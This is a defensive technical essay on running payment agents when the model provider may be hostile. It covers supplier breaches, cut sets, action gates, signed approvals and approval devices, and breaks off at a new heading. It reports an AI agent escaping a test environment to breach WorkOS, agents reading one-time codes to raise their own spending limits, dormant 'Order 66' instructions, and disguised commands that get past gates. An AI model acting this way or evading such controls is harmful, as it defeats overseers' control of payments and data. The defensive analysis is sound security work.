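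One such mechanism defeated a two-person rule at LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that relays requests to many model providers. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports the project's own analysis, which says that the project had required a device-locked account to approve each release. In the week of the attack, it relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. An attacker who already held the organisation owner's access token used it to steal tokens from two engineers, then triggered a malicious release on 21 October 2026 with one and approved it with the other. The cut set appeared to be {first engineer, second engineer} but was actually {owner's token}, because that token gave access to both engineers' tokens. The release received about 49,000 downloads, according to the security firm Wiz, and a firm that used the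 library in both its gate and its verifier could have lost both at once.

A breach at a model provider can also reach the machines of people who never dealt with that provider. Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, found credentials in them, and used those credentials to enter Cursor's business software. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received the affected versions, which tried to install a backdoor for remote login. If one of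 those users had maintained an action gate, the attacker might have got into the gate as well, and a list of the gate's direct suppliers would not have included Fireworks.

### The supplier breaches of November 2026

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers breaches that three widely used companies disclosed within four days. WorkOS provides sign-in for other companies' applications, Northflank hosts applications and databases, and Trigger.dev runs background tasks. A careful trace would show any of them as a shared dependency if the gate relied on it and so did the provider or the verifier. Whether these breaches would have defeated a claim depends on what the intruders accessed.

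As far as anyone has found, the WorkOS breach did not reach the sign-in service. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence of access to production services or application data. Four days later, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that the exposure was limited to sales and customer-support systems, a finding that an independent forensics firm validated. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. It was running ARTEX, an attack framework that extortion gangs and espionage groups now use, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The agent first got in on 25 October, through an internal tool that WorkOS had left open to the internet with a predictable credential. WorkOS noticed on 30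 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

A firm that used WorkOS to sign in to both its gate and its verifier would therefore have kept both. It would still have had reason to warn its staff about phishing, because the exposed data included names, telephone numbers and excerpts from support conversations. OpenAI's customers also had reason to do so after the Mixpanel breach.

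Northflank's breach was more serious for its customers. On 30 October the company told them to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted." Environment variables are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and customers commonly keep passwords and keys in them. Users then reported that strangers had used their keys for AI services. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected. Trigger.dev's technology chief wrote on 1 November that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some organisations, and that the company had e-mailed their account owners (Allam, *Security Disclosure*, 2026).

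Suppose the invented firm had hosted its gate on Northflank and kept the payment key in an environment variable. The attacker could then have instructed the bank directly, so {Northflank} would have been a cut set for the approval claim in the gate arrangement. If the verifier had run there too, with its signing key stored the same way, {Northflank} alone would have replaced the pair {gate, verifier} as a cut set, and the third arrangement would have been hardly better than the second. If the firm had stored only its key for the model there, the attacker could have run up a large bill but not paid an invoice.

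Customers also had little time to react. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) puts the first alarm at 12:43 German time and the public notice at 14:40, nearly two hours later. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in two other cases that Wiz traced, thieves tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of getting access to them.

Using two different suppliers would have helped, but perhaps less than it seems, because suppliers with separate owners and separate flaws can still fail in the same month if they hold the same kind of valuable secret. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that had security incidents between October and early November. It found no common vulnerability and not enough evidence to blame a single group, but several of the attackers wanted keys for AI models and went wherever customers stored them.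 *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), written for the hosting company Railway, describes the company's own breach as probably one of a series against platform companies.

Railway's later account also shows a limit of tracing dependencies from outside. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder took a credential meant for tasks such as uploading software images, and an internal system wrongly accepted it as fully trusted. This was an early step towards decrypting the variables of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. No customer could have found that mistake by asking who administers what, so the firm has to treat such a supplier as a single component that may fail as a whole.

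As with Hugging Face, the first account of what the intruders had reached at Fireworks later changed. According to Infobae, Fireworks stated in a bulletin on the breach it detected on 6 October that it had found no evidence of access to customers' queries. Notion, a note-taking service that used Fireworks, learned of the intrusion on 2 November, when only synthetic test data was thought to be affected. It cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning, before that account changed. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks warned of real customer records on 6 November, and that by 8 November the list of stolen data included transcripts of users' chats.

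### Cut sets for defenders

Cut sets can also help choose defences. Matsuoka uses them this way for an attack in which a message triggers a dormant instruction in many agents at once. He calls it "Order 66", after the command that turns a fictional army on those it protects. The instruction can reach agents by three routes: someone plants it before release, someone plants it afterwards in memory or configuration, or agents pass it to one another. Whatever the route, the damage needs the same five conditions, which Matsuoka calls the destructive core: the instruction stays dormant, something activates it, the agent has authority to act, valuable targets are within reach, and recovery fails.

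In simplified logical form this is

harm = (before release OR after release OR peer to peer) AND dormancy AND activation AND authority AND targets AND failed recovery.

An attacker needs all five conditions and one of the three routes, so a defender can prevent the harm by removing any one condition or closing all three routes. Matsuoka looks for minimal sets of controls that do this, meaning that removing any control from the set would reopen a path. Scanning model files is not enough because it may catch an instruction planted before release but will not catch one that arrives later in an agent's memory. Deleting the activating e-mail is not enough either, because another trigger could still activate the instruction.

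A hostile provider makes the choice easier, because it can plant the instruction, keep it dormant and activate it on its own systems, and a deployer can hardly rely on removing those elements. The deployer at least partly controls authority, targets and recovery. Two of the four controls that Matsuoka considers most reliable act on these: independent mediation of what agents may do, which an action gate provides, and protected recovery. The other two are a record of where stored instructions came from and isolation that stops agents from infecting one another.

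Matsuoka illustrates that last control with a calculation for two classes of agent. Each infected agent creates, on average, less than one new infection within its own class, so an outbreak in either class alone would die out. But infections also cross between the classes, and the combined growth factor (the spectral radius, or largest eigenvalue, of the matrix of infection rates) is 1.092 per generation, enough to sustain the outbreak. External isolation and limits on stored instructions reduce it to 0.381. The inputs are synthetic, so the results can't be used to predict how real agents would behave. Like the shared library, though, the example shows that checking each component separately can miss an important connection between them.

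### What recent architectures take on trust

Designs for governing agents also contain trust assumptions, and a deployer that adopts a design inherits its assumptions. AgentCity, a framework for many interacting agents, explicitly assumes that model providers are honest. Three other designs from 2026 leave the deployer to work out more of the assumptions itself.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties what an agent may do to the evidence that currently supports it. An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

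Valid(e, t) AND Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report may be perfectly genuine and yet no longer apply, because the firm has since changed the model. When the agent's authority shrinks, a version number goes up, and the enforcement point refuses actions approved under the old number. In Shajari's example, a trading order approved under version 41 is still waiting in a queue when the agent's limit falls, and the enforcement point rejects it under version 42.

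This is useful for the last two steps of the procedure, but it has a gap if the provider is hostile. Re-evaluation starts when somebody has detected or derived a change. If a provider secretly swaps the model and keeps the old name, the system has nothing to detect, so the old test report would remain in force. A firm could narrow the gap by refusing to count evidence that only the provider can vouch for. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker and claims results only for that domain.

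*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) governs what an agent may do but leaves the model out of scope and does not guarantee how it behaves. A model under an attacker's control is then like any other compromised agent, and its authority cannot exceed the authority shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This approach is well suited to the case of a hostile provider, as long as the provider does not run the governance.

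Four of the five planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) depend on the reasoning plane, which decides whether an action may go ahead. The four enforce that decision, and any of them can stop an action by failing to carry it out. But if an intruder controls the reasoning plane, the other four may well enforce a false permission. For a claim about wrongful permissions, {reasoning plane} is probably a cut set on its own, so it matters a great deal who hosts it. Tallam argues for the design's correctness properties but does not formally prove them, and has measured only the core of the policy engine.

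Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, argue that data access stays within policy if their stated assumptions about trust and atomicity hold. Atomicity means that a check and the action it permits happen as one uninterruptible step. They also assign an owner to each part of the system, so that someone tracing evidence knows whom to ask: the business task, the software that governs it, the machines that run it and the company's data each have one. They point out, though, that one team may run several parts, so the four parts may share an administrator. Their reference model behaved as specified in all 1,024 combinations of a set of synthetic faults, but it ran as a single process, so the test doesn't show whether parts with separate owners would fail independently.

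### Standards and regulation

None of the seven groups of frameworks and regulations that Zhou and colleagues mapped covers the model's identity or the bill from the customer's side. Rules for a particular industry may require more.

Otherwise the invented firm would have to ask in its own contract for proof that the contracted model read each invoice. A promise alone is of limited use, because it comes from the provider and fails at the fourth step with the provider's other statements. The firm would have an assurance that survives that step if the contract let an outside party check which model ran, using evidence that the provider cannot produce alone.

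## Enforcing limits on actions outside the provider

A firm that wants its payment limits to hold against a hostile provider has to enforce them somewhere the provider cannot reach. For an agent that pays invoices, this means placing an action gate between the model and the bank to check each proposed payment against what the firm permits. The gate doesn't have to interpret the invoice or evaluate the model's reasoning.

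### From proposal to payment

Suppose the agent reads a $4,200 invoice from a supplier the firm already uses. The payment then takes five steps:

1. The model proposes a typed action, which is a record with fixed fields: the operation (pay an invoice), the supplier's number, the amount and the invoice number. It has no field for a bank account, because the gate takes the account from the firm's own supplier list.
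2. The gate adds facts that the model must not supply, such as which agent is asking and in which session.
3. The gate checks the complete request against fixed rules and the current state. It looks up whether the supplier is on the list, whether the firm has already paid this invoice, and whether the payment stays within $5,000 and keeps the day's total within $50,000. The running total comes from the gate's own records.
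4. A separate program, the executor, holds the payment key. It confirms that the approval is recent, unused and meant for this exact request, and then instructs the bank once.
5. The gate logs the proposal, the decision and the rule behind it, and the executor adds the bank's reply.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, show how to tie an approval to one exact request. The gate writes the request ρ (its operation, caller, session, inputs and context) in a fixed format and computes

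h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)).

Canon is the fixed format, and k is a secret key that only the gate and the executor hold. The result h is a short code that changes if any field changes and nobody can compute without k. The approval includes h, and the executor recomputes the code from the request it receives. If someone has changed $4,200 to $4,900 after approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses the request, even though $4,900 is within the limit.

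Ma and Schmid prove that an attacker in full control of the agent can get an unapproved action through only with probability

Pr[success] ≤ Pr[forged approval] + Pr[two requests share a code],

and standard cryptography makes both terms negligible. The proof also has premises that a real installation could easily violate. Every route to an outside action must pass through the executor, the request must include every field that could change the outcome, and the list of used approvals must survive a crash.

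Mistakes in enforcing these limits are easy to miss. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an approval gate for agents that run commands on a computer. The first version compared only the description of an action, so an attacker could get a file approved, replace its contents and then run it. A later version accepted approvals that had already been used. Jing found both faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

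### Why the provider gets neither the key nor the rules

A hostile provider can write the model's answers itself, so the gate treats each answer as a request and must reach the same decision whoever wrote it. It therefore ignores any explanation attached to the request, including a claim that the finance director has already agreed.

A provider that holds the payment key, or any other credential that works directly on the firm's systems, can bypass the gate. Controlling who holds credentials is harder when agents delegate work to other agents, because each agent needs some authority of its own. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) addresses this by putting a broker between agents and tools. The broker gives each agent a short-lived token for its task. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that can narrow the permission but not widen it, and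 ties the token to the receiving agent's identity so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere.

As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, one attack in their tests succeeded because the attacker had a stolen token and could also present the victim's identity. The service that issues agents' identities therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, and the model provider should not run it. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that three common frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) set no limits of this kind by default, so a firm that uses one has to add its own gate.

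Being able to change the gate's rules is as useful to a provider as having the key. If the provider could raise the limit to $500,000 or add an account to the supplier list, the gate would approve its payment even while working correctly. The rules include the supplier list, the daily total and the gate's software updates. An agent that updates suppliers' bank details from incoming e-mail can also change the rules, so the firm should have people make those changes by a route the agent cannot use.

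### Structured actions or free-form commands

Typed actions work best against a hostile provider because they leave little to interpret. With free-form commands, the gate has to work out what the text will do, and the same action can be written in many ways. Jing collected 15 families of disguise for forbidden commands, such as alternative names for one folder or a Python script in place of a system command. Of the disguised attacks that could work at all, 98.3% succeeded when run directly. A gate that searched the command text for forbidden patterns still let 43.6% through.

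A version that accepted only typed actions let through 22.2% of attacks, but it was tested on only 18 attacks instead of 117, so the two rates are not comparable. A better argument for typed actions is that they remove whole categories of attack. If the only available operation is paying a listed supplier, no request can delete a file, however it is worded.

Some agents, such as programming agents, can't work this way because they have to run commands that nobody listed in advance. The firm then needs a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system blocks access to everything outside a permitted area. In Jing's benchmark, adding the sandbox reduced successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%, a larger reduction than some of the more elaborate parts of the gate achieved.

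### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, define a fixed-rule gate with three possible decisions. For a request x,

- D(x) = deny, if any matching rule forbids the action;
- D(x) = review, if no rule forbids it but a matching rule calls for a person, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches at all;
- D(x) = allow, otherwise.

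The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and an unknown action goes to a person. The rules check for each required type of evidence, so ten irrelevant documents cannot replace a missing purchase order. For the invented firm, the rules would deny an invoice from an unlisted supplier, send a $6,000 invoice for review, and allow a $4,200 invoice from a listed supplier with its purchase order.

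A language model can judge cases that the rules' writers did not foresee, and it may do so better than the rules. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared both approaches on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, which two reviewers had labelled independently. Gemma 4 31B matched the reviewers' labels on 146 cases, and the fixed rules matched them on 120. Neither allowed anything that the reviewers would have stopped. All 30 of the fixed rules' errors were harmless cases sent to a person unnecessarily. The reviewers agreed with each other on every case, which suggests that the cases were fairly clear-cut.

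Models did much worse on hostile requests. Jing told three hosted models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They let through 94.7% of the attempts to bypass the restrictions. This figure counts "ask for confirmation" as permission, on the assumption that a lone agent would confirm its own request, so it overstates the danger when a person answers instead. The models were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

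If the provider is hostile, a judge model rented from it is also under the attacker's control. A sensible compromise is to let a model make the gate stricter but never more lenient. The model may refer a permitted payment to a person for review, but may not release one that the rules have stopped. Jing suggests a similar combination, though he did not test it.

### An ordinary server or an isolated virtual machine

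The gate can run on an ordinary server in the firm's network if the agent only sends it proposals. It needs more protection when the agent runs code of its own or the provider's software runs on the firm's machines, because the agent can then try to break into the gate.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the gate, the credentials and the log in another. The processor's hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so all its traffic and file requests pass through the other machine. The agent holds only dummy credentials, which the gate replaces with real ones in requests to approved addresses. The gate should confine even an agent that takes over its own operating system, provided that the hardware and its firmware work as intended.

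Airlock checks where a request is going and what kind of web request it is, but not how much money it moves. The example firm would still need its payment rules, which could run inside the protected machine. Airlock also copies its log to an external ledger that Microsoft operates, so an intruder who later takes control of Airlock cannot alter the earlier entries there. A firm that rents its model through Microsoft's cloud should keep that copy somewhere else.

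### When the gate is unavailable

A gate will sometimes be down, so the firm has to decide in advance how to handle payments during an outage. Letting the agent pay directly is the worst choice, because an attacker could then bypass the gate by crashing it. The safe default is to refuse the agent's payments and have staff pay urgent invoices by hand through the bank's website.

Jing tested refusal by deliberately damaging his own system in 32 cases, for example by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable. The system refused as intended in 87.5% of them. Airlock opens a new encrypted web connection only after the external ledger has confirmed the log entry, so a ledger outage would presumably stop the agent from making new connections.

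When the gate is working and refuses a request, it can offer a harmless alternative. SecureClaw replies with a message from a fixed set of templates, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. In a sample of 50 tasks under attack, these messages raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded. Because the templates are fixed, the messages reveal nothing about the protected data.

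### Measured results

The five designs solve different parts of the problem, and their authors tested them in different ways. The table shows what each evaluation measured.

| Design | What the tests used | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties, Jing | Prewritten commands of the kind a hostile agent might send | 7.7%, against 98.3% with no gate | 6 of 54 tasks (11.1%) | Under 1 ms to find a recent approval among 50,000 log entries |
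| SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid | Live models reading hostile text; scripted attacks by a hostile agent | Hostile text: 0.6% and 0% on two benchmarks, against 31.5% and 91.7% undefended. Scripted: 0 of 25 | 59 of 97 ordinary tasks completed, against 68 undefended | About 15 ms per policy check |
| VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Synthetic requests, some with forged, outdated or contradictory evidence | No wrongful permission in 60,000 cases | 30 of 80 acceptable cases sent to a person, in the separate set of 150 | About 10 ms |
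| Delegation broker, Dantuluri and Sundi | Scripted attacks and forged tokens; no live model | 0 of 4 attack scenarios, 0 of 11 attacks on the broker, 0 of 200,000 forged tokens | Not measured | 0.0026 ms |
| Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues | Ordinary tasks with a live model, to measure speed | Not measured | Not measured | Tasks took 7% longer, or 11% with the external log |

None of these tests used a live model under an attacker's control. SecureClaw came closest. In one kind of test, an honest model read text containing hostile instructions. In the other, scripts played an agent that was hostile throughout and tried to change recipients, forge approvals and reuse old ones. The separation-of-duties design and the delegation broker also assume a hostile agent, and their tests used prepared attacks to represent it. VeriWeave Govern's threat model includes an agent that manipulates its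 own requests and the evidence for them, and its tests used synthetic requests to represent that agent. Airlock's design assumes an agent that is hostile from the start, but its published measurements cover only performance.

A script is a reasonable substitute for a hostile model insofar as the gate receives only the request, and a forged approval is invalid whoever wrote it. But scripts don't learn from refusals. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents got in even though most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. A hostile provider could probe a gate just as persistently, so the zeros in the table are best read as meaning that no holes are known.

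Some of the figures are also weaker than they look. The 60,000 cases for VeriWeave Govern came from a generator that used the same ideas about evidence and review as the gate, so close agreement was likely. The 7.7% for the separation-of-duties design relies on a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks for real, 5 of 66 had an effect. That is nearly the same rate, but the model had not predicted that any of those five would work. One was a real escape from the sandbox, which blocked deletions outside its permitted area on one disk volume but not on another. Airlock ran on a development board that imitates the intended hardware, because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available. The creators of all five designs did the evaluations themselves, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

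The broker's most useful result may be its measure of how far damage can spread. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent with an ordinary shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions available in the simulated company, while one with a narrowed token could perform an average of 1.5, which made up its assigned task. This average stays the same however large the company becomes.

The added delay is minor compared with the half second to two seconds a model typically takes to answer. Lost or postponed work is a bigger problem, and much of it depends on how the rules are written. When two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, ran rules equivalent to VeriWeave Govern's, they sent the same number of harmless cases to a person as it did. In the separation-of-duties tests, the gate refused no legitimate tasks. Six were lost, all because the sandbox permitted a smaller area than the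 gate did, which better configuration could fix.

Stricter designs can prevent agents from completing far more ordinary tasks. Ma and Schmid also tested CaMeL, which commits the agent to a plan based on the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on one benchmark, where SecureClaw missed four, but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. An invoice agent does much the same thing every day, so a strict design would probably prevent fewer of its tasks than those of a general office assistant.

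### If part of the gate is compromised

A gate lets the firm trust a few smaller components instead of the provider, so the firm should know what an attacker could do with control of each one. SecureClaw divides the gate's work between a gateway, which prepares requests and controls what the agent can read, and a policy engine, which decides whether to allow the requests. A protected store keeps sensitive data away from the agent. Ma and Schmid describe what is lost when each component is compromised, and the last column of the table applies their analysis to the invented firm.

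| Compromised component | Guarantee lost | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, including the model | None, apart from information the gateway releases and actions the rules permit | False proposals, all still subject to the limits |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data the agent reads; approvals may no longer mean what they appear to mean | A request reaches the policy engine with a false description |
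| Protected store | Secrecy of stored data, and possibly its accuracy | The executor may look up a false account number |
| Policy engine | Control over actions, and secrecy of the requests it sees | Approval of a $40,000 payment that the rules forbid |
| Executor | All control over actions, and possibly secrecy of the data it uses | Payments to anyone, with no approval |

A failure in the gateway, the policy engine or the executor is enough by itself to let a forbidden payment out (each is a cut set in the earlier analysis). The model provider must therefore not run any of them, and the firm should keep them small.

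SecureClaw also offers a version with two policy evaluators, neither of which sees the whole request. It is designed for privacy and does not provide the security of a two-key rule. According to Ma and Schmid, one dishonest evaluator can submit a false result with a valid signature, and the gate then no longer guarantees correct decisions even if the other evaluator is honest. A firm that adopted this version for extra security would have added another single point of failure. This version also increases the time for a policy check from about 15 ms to 149 ms.

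### What the payment caps are worth

The caps let the firm put a number on its worst case. Suppose the provider turns hostile and the firm takes two days to notice. With a daily limit of $50,000, the loss is at most

$50,000 × 2 = $100,000.

All of the money would go to approved suppliers. Unless the attacker works with one of them or controls its bank account, the firm can ask for the money back or deduct it from later invoices. If the payment key and the limits were both held at the provider, the firm could lose the entire account balance.

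The figure depends on several details:

- **How the gate counts a day.** If the total resets at midnight, a fraud that starts late on Monday and lasts 48 hours falls on three calendar days and can take $150,000. A limit on any 24-hour period keeps the loss to $100,000.
- **Simultaneous requests.** If two $5,000 requests arrive when the total is $45,000 and the gate checks both before recording either, it will pay $55,000 that day. The check and the update must happen as one step.
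- **The director's approval.** Payments beyond the limits need her consent, so a provider that can forge it can exceed both caps.
- **The time to discovery.** Each additional day costs up to another $50,000, so a daily comparison of the bank statement with the firm's orders may be worth more than a slightly lower cap.

A cap on payments to each supplier would also help. If no supplier could receive more than $10,000 a day without approval, a single dishonest supplier could collect at most $20,000 in two days. The firm would need higher caps for a few large suppliers, and an attacker would then prefer those accounts.

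### What a gate cannot stop

A hostile provider can do harm without breaking the gate's rules. It can propose paying a $4,900 invoice for goods that never arrived, if the supplier is on the list. Four attacks got past SecureClaw on the benchmark of 629, all of them actions that the rules allowed. Three involved the wrong recipient or missing context, and one involved the wrong object. Ma and Schmid recommend rules that tie each action more closely to its recipient, object and stage of work. For invoices, this means requiring a matching purchase order and proof of delivery from records that the agent cannot edit. A provider can also do harm by proposing nothing, so that bills go unpaid. The gate can't detect that, but a list of overdue invoices from the accounting system can show it.

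The gate doesn't check advice the agent gives to people, which may be false. The agent might tell a clerk that a supplier has changed banks and ask her to update the list. If she does, she has used her own authority to change the rules, and the gate will then allow payments to the attacker. The five evaluations provide no evidence about this kind of deception. The available defense is for staff to confirm new bank details by calling a number they already had, and to treat whatever the agent tells them as unverified.

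A gate also cannot recall data that the provider has already received. Airlock's network rules cannot prevent the disclosure either, because an agent with a rented model must be allowed to contact the provider. The only protection is to send the provider less data. SecureClaw's gateway keeps the full invoice in the protected store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, amount and due date. The executor replaces the reference with the real document only when it carries out an approved action. Since the agent never holds the full invoice, it cannot pass it on to the provider.

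This reduces disclosure but does not eliminate it. The summary replaces account numbers and e-mail addresses with placeholders but can include up to 512 characters of each text field. Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of documents that differed in one sensitive detail, and the summaries revealed the difference in 35 of them. The method also relies on someone marking the sensitive fields correctly. When the researchers deliberately left about 1% of these fields unmarked, protected data leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. When they left 20% unmarked, it leaked in 85.

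Many small thefts can add up to more than one large one. A provider that diverts $500 each working day takes $125,000 in a year of 250 working days, which exceeds the two-day maximum without ever coming near the daily limit. Monthly or quarterly caps help somewhat, but genuine spending counts toward the same caps and hides the theft. The evaluations above tested only single requests or short sequences, so they provide no evidence about slow fraud. The better defense is to apply the purchase-order check to every payment and have staff confirm a random sample of payments with the suppliers.

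## Giving approval through a channel the provider cannot forge

An action gate can refuse every payment above $5,000 that lacks the finance director's approval, but only if it can tell a real approval from a forged one. If she approves in the provider's app, the gate receives only a message from the provider's servers that she pressed a button. A hostile provider can send that message when she hasn't pressed it, or resend one from last week. It can also show her a $6,000 payment to a familiar supplier and use her click to approve a $40,000 payment to someone else.

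*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar of banks. The code that authorises a remote payment must be valid for only one amount and one payee, the customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

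Agent software mostly lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten tools for building and running agents. They could test whether an action can be changed after approval in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of those, other code or whoever resumed the paused agent could change it. By their reading, none of the tools produces an approval record that an outsider can verify.

### The stolen Microsoft key

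Intruders have forged identities at a major provider before. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge authentication tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made its tokens valid for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so.

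A forged token replaces the whole login, so a second login step would not have helped the victims. An approval that relies on the provider's sign-in system has the same weakness, because whoever holds the signing key can approve anything in the director's name. The intruders in 2023 wanted e-mail, but the same method would have worked for payments.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day a detection rule they had written raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service, and it might have failed against intruders who could alter that log. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary credentials, and recognised the forged tokens on 26 June. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft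 still did not know in March 2024 how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

### A $40,000 invoice with new bank details

Suppose a long-standing supplier sends the invented firm an invoice for $40,000, with a note that it has changed banks. The gate takes account numbers from the firm's own supplier list, so it would pay the old account. That is the right result if the note is a fraud and the wrong one if it is true. The firm has to decide whether to change the list as well as whether to pay, and it can do both without relying on the provider:

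1. **Take the exact action from the gate.** The gate writes out the request that the executor would carry out, with the supplier, full account number, amount and invoice number. The agent's description of the payment plays no part.
2. **Fetch the facts from their original source.** A clerk takes the purchase order from the purchasing system and proof of delivery from the warehouse. She then phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, because a number from the invoice or the agent might reach the attacker. If the supplier confirms the change, two employees update the list by a route the agent cannot use, and the gate rewrites the request with the new account.
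3. **Display the action on a device the provider does not control.** The director sees every field of the request, with a warning that the firm has never paid this account before.
4. **Sign the action's hash with a key held on that device.** The hash is a digest of the request, which the device computes from the same request it has just displayed.
5. **Add an expiry time and a single-use number.** The signature must cover both, or an attacker could replace them. Thirty minutes might be a reasonable limit for a payment.
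6. **Have the executor check everything.** It holds the payment key, so it makes the last check before the money leaves.

If ρ is the request, n the single-use number and t the expiry time, the device computes

h = SHA-256(Canon(ρ, n, t))  and  σ = Sign(sk, h),

where Canon is again a fixed format and sk is the director's private key. The executor computes its own hash h′ from the request it is about to send, and pays only if

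Verify(pk, h′, σ) = 1  AND  now < t  AND  n is unused.

The executor needs only the director's public key pk, which can check signatures but not create them. SecureClaw's approval code instead relies on a secret that the gate and the executor share, so either could forge it. Requiring the director's signature prevents an intruder who controls the gate from forging her consent, but an intruder who controls the executor can still act without it.

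Like SecureClaw's code, the executor refuses a request that changed after approval, or an approval that has expired or already been used. The request and the signature can travel through the provider's network because tampering would invalidate the signature, though the provider could still delay or drop them. The executor has to mark the single-use number as used before it contacts the bank. If it crashes between those two steps, staff should ask the bank whether the payment went out before they request another approval.

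### What the approval device must do

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that secure approval requires some separate, trusted device or place. If everything a person reads and types passes through a machine the attacker controls, and she has no secret the machine has not seen, then the attacker knows everything she knows. It can therefore work out the reply she would send to approve a request, and send it. The proof concerns an agent that has taken over its user's computer, but the argument applies equally to an approval app run by a hostile provider.

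A trusted device is not enough by itself. It must also meet one condition on the person's side and one on the side of the service that checks the approval:

- **Person and device.** The device shows her something the attacker cannot read, such as a code, or accepts input the attacker cannot fake, such as a button press under a screen the attacker cannot alter.
- **Device and service.** The service can confirm that the signing key belongs to the device, or can send the device a secret.

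Without the second condition, an attacker could register its own key as the director's. Phones and some hardware devices use attestation to prove where their keys came from. A firm could probably get the same result by handing the director the device in person and copying its public key into the executor.

Many familiar methods fail these conditions, including one-time codes sent by text message or e-mail. In experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, agents with access to a user's mailbox often read such codes and raised their own spending limits. A USB security key protects its signing key well, but it has no screen, so a touch does not show which action the person meant to approve. Hardware that meets the conditions includes some cryptocurrency wallets, which would need a purpose-built app, and a device that banks issue to their customers.

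The researchers built Countersign, an app for ordinary phones, to avoid buying special hardware. The director reads the request on the phone and approves it with her fingerprint or face. The phone then signs the request with a key she cannot copy off the phone, so she can't give the key to the agent to save herself trouble. Countersign still relies on the phone's operating system to display the right text. An iPhone gives the service no evidence about whether someone has broken the operating system's protections. An Android phone gives new evidence with each approval, but that evidence does not reveal an attack made since the phone last started.

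The attestation evidence also depends on Apple's or Google's signing keys, so a firm that rents its model from Google should not count an Android phone as fully independent of its provider.

The evidence that a separate device helps is limited. When Kodathala and colleagues compared a phone with a trusted confirmation window on the agent's computer, the results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing approvals. But the tests never gave the attacker control of that computer's screen, which is the main threat a phone protects against. If the director's computer runs the provider's desktop software, she needs the separate device.

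Their own system, ASU, also has a display gap, because the firm's gateway serves the approval page and the phone signs a hash without showing it. A compromised gateway could display one payment and obtain a signature for another. Countersign avoids this problem because its phone app both displays and signs the request.

### Three designs that come close

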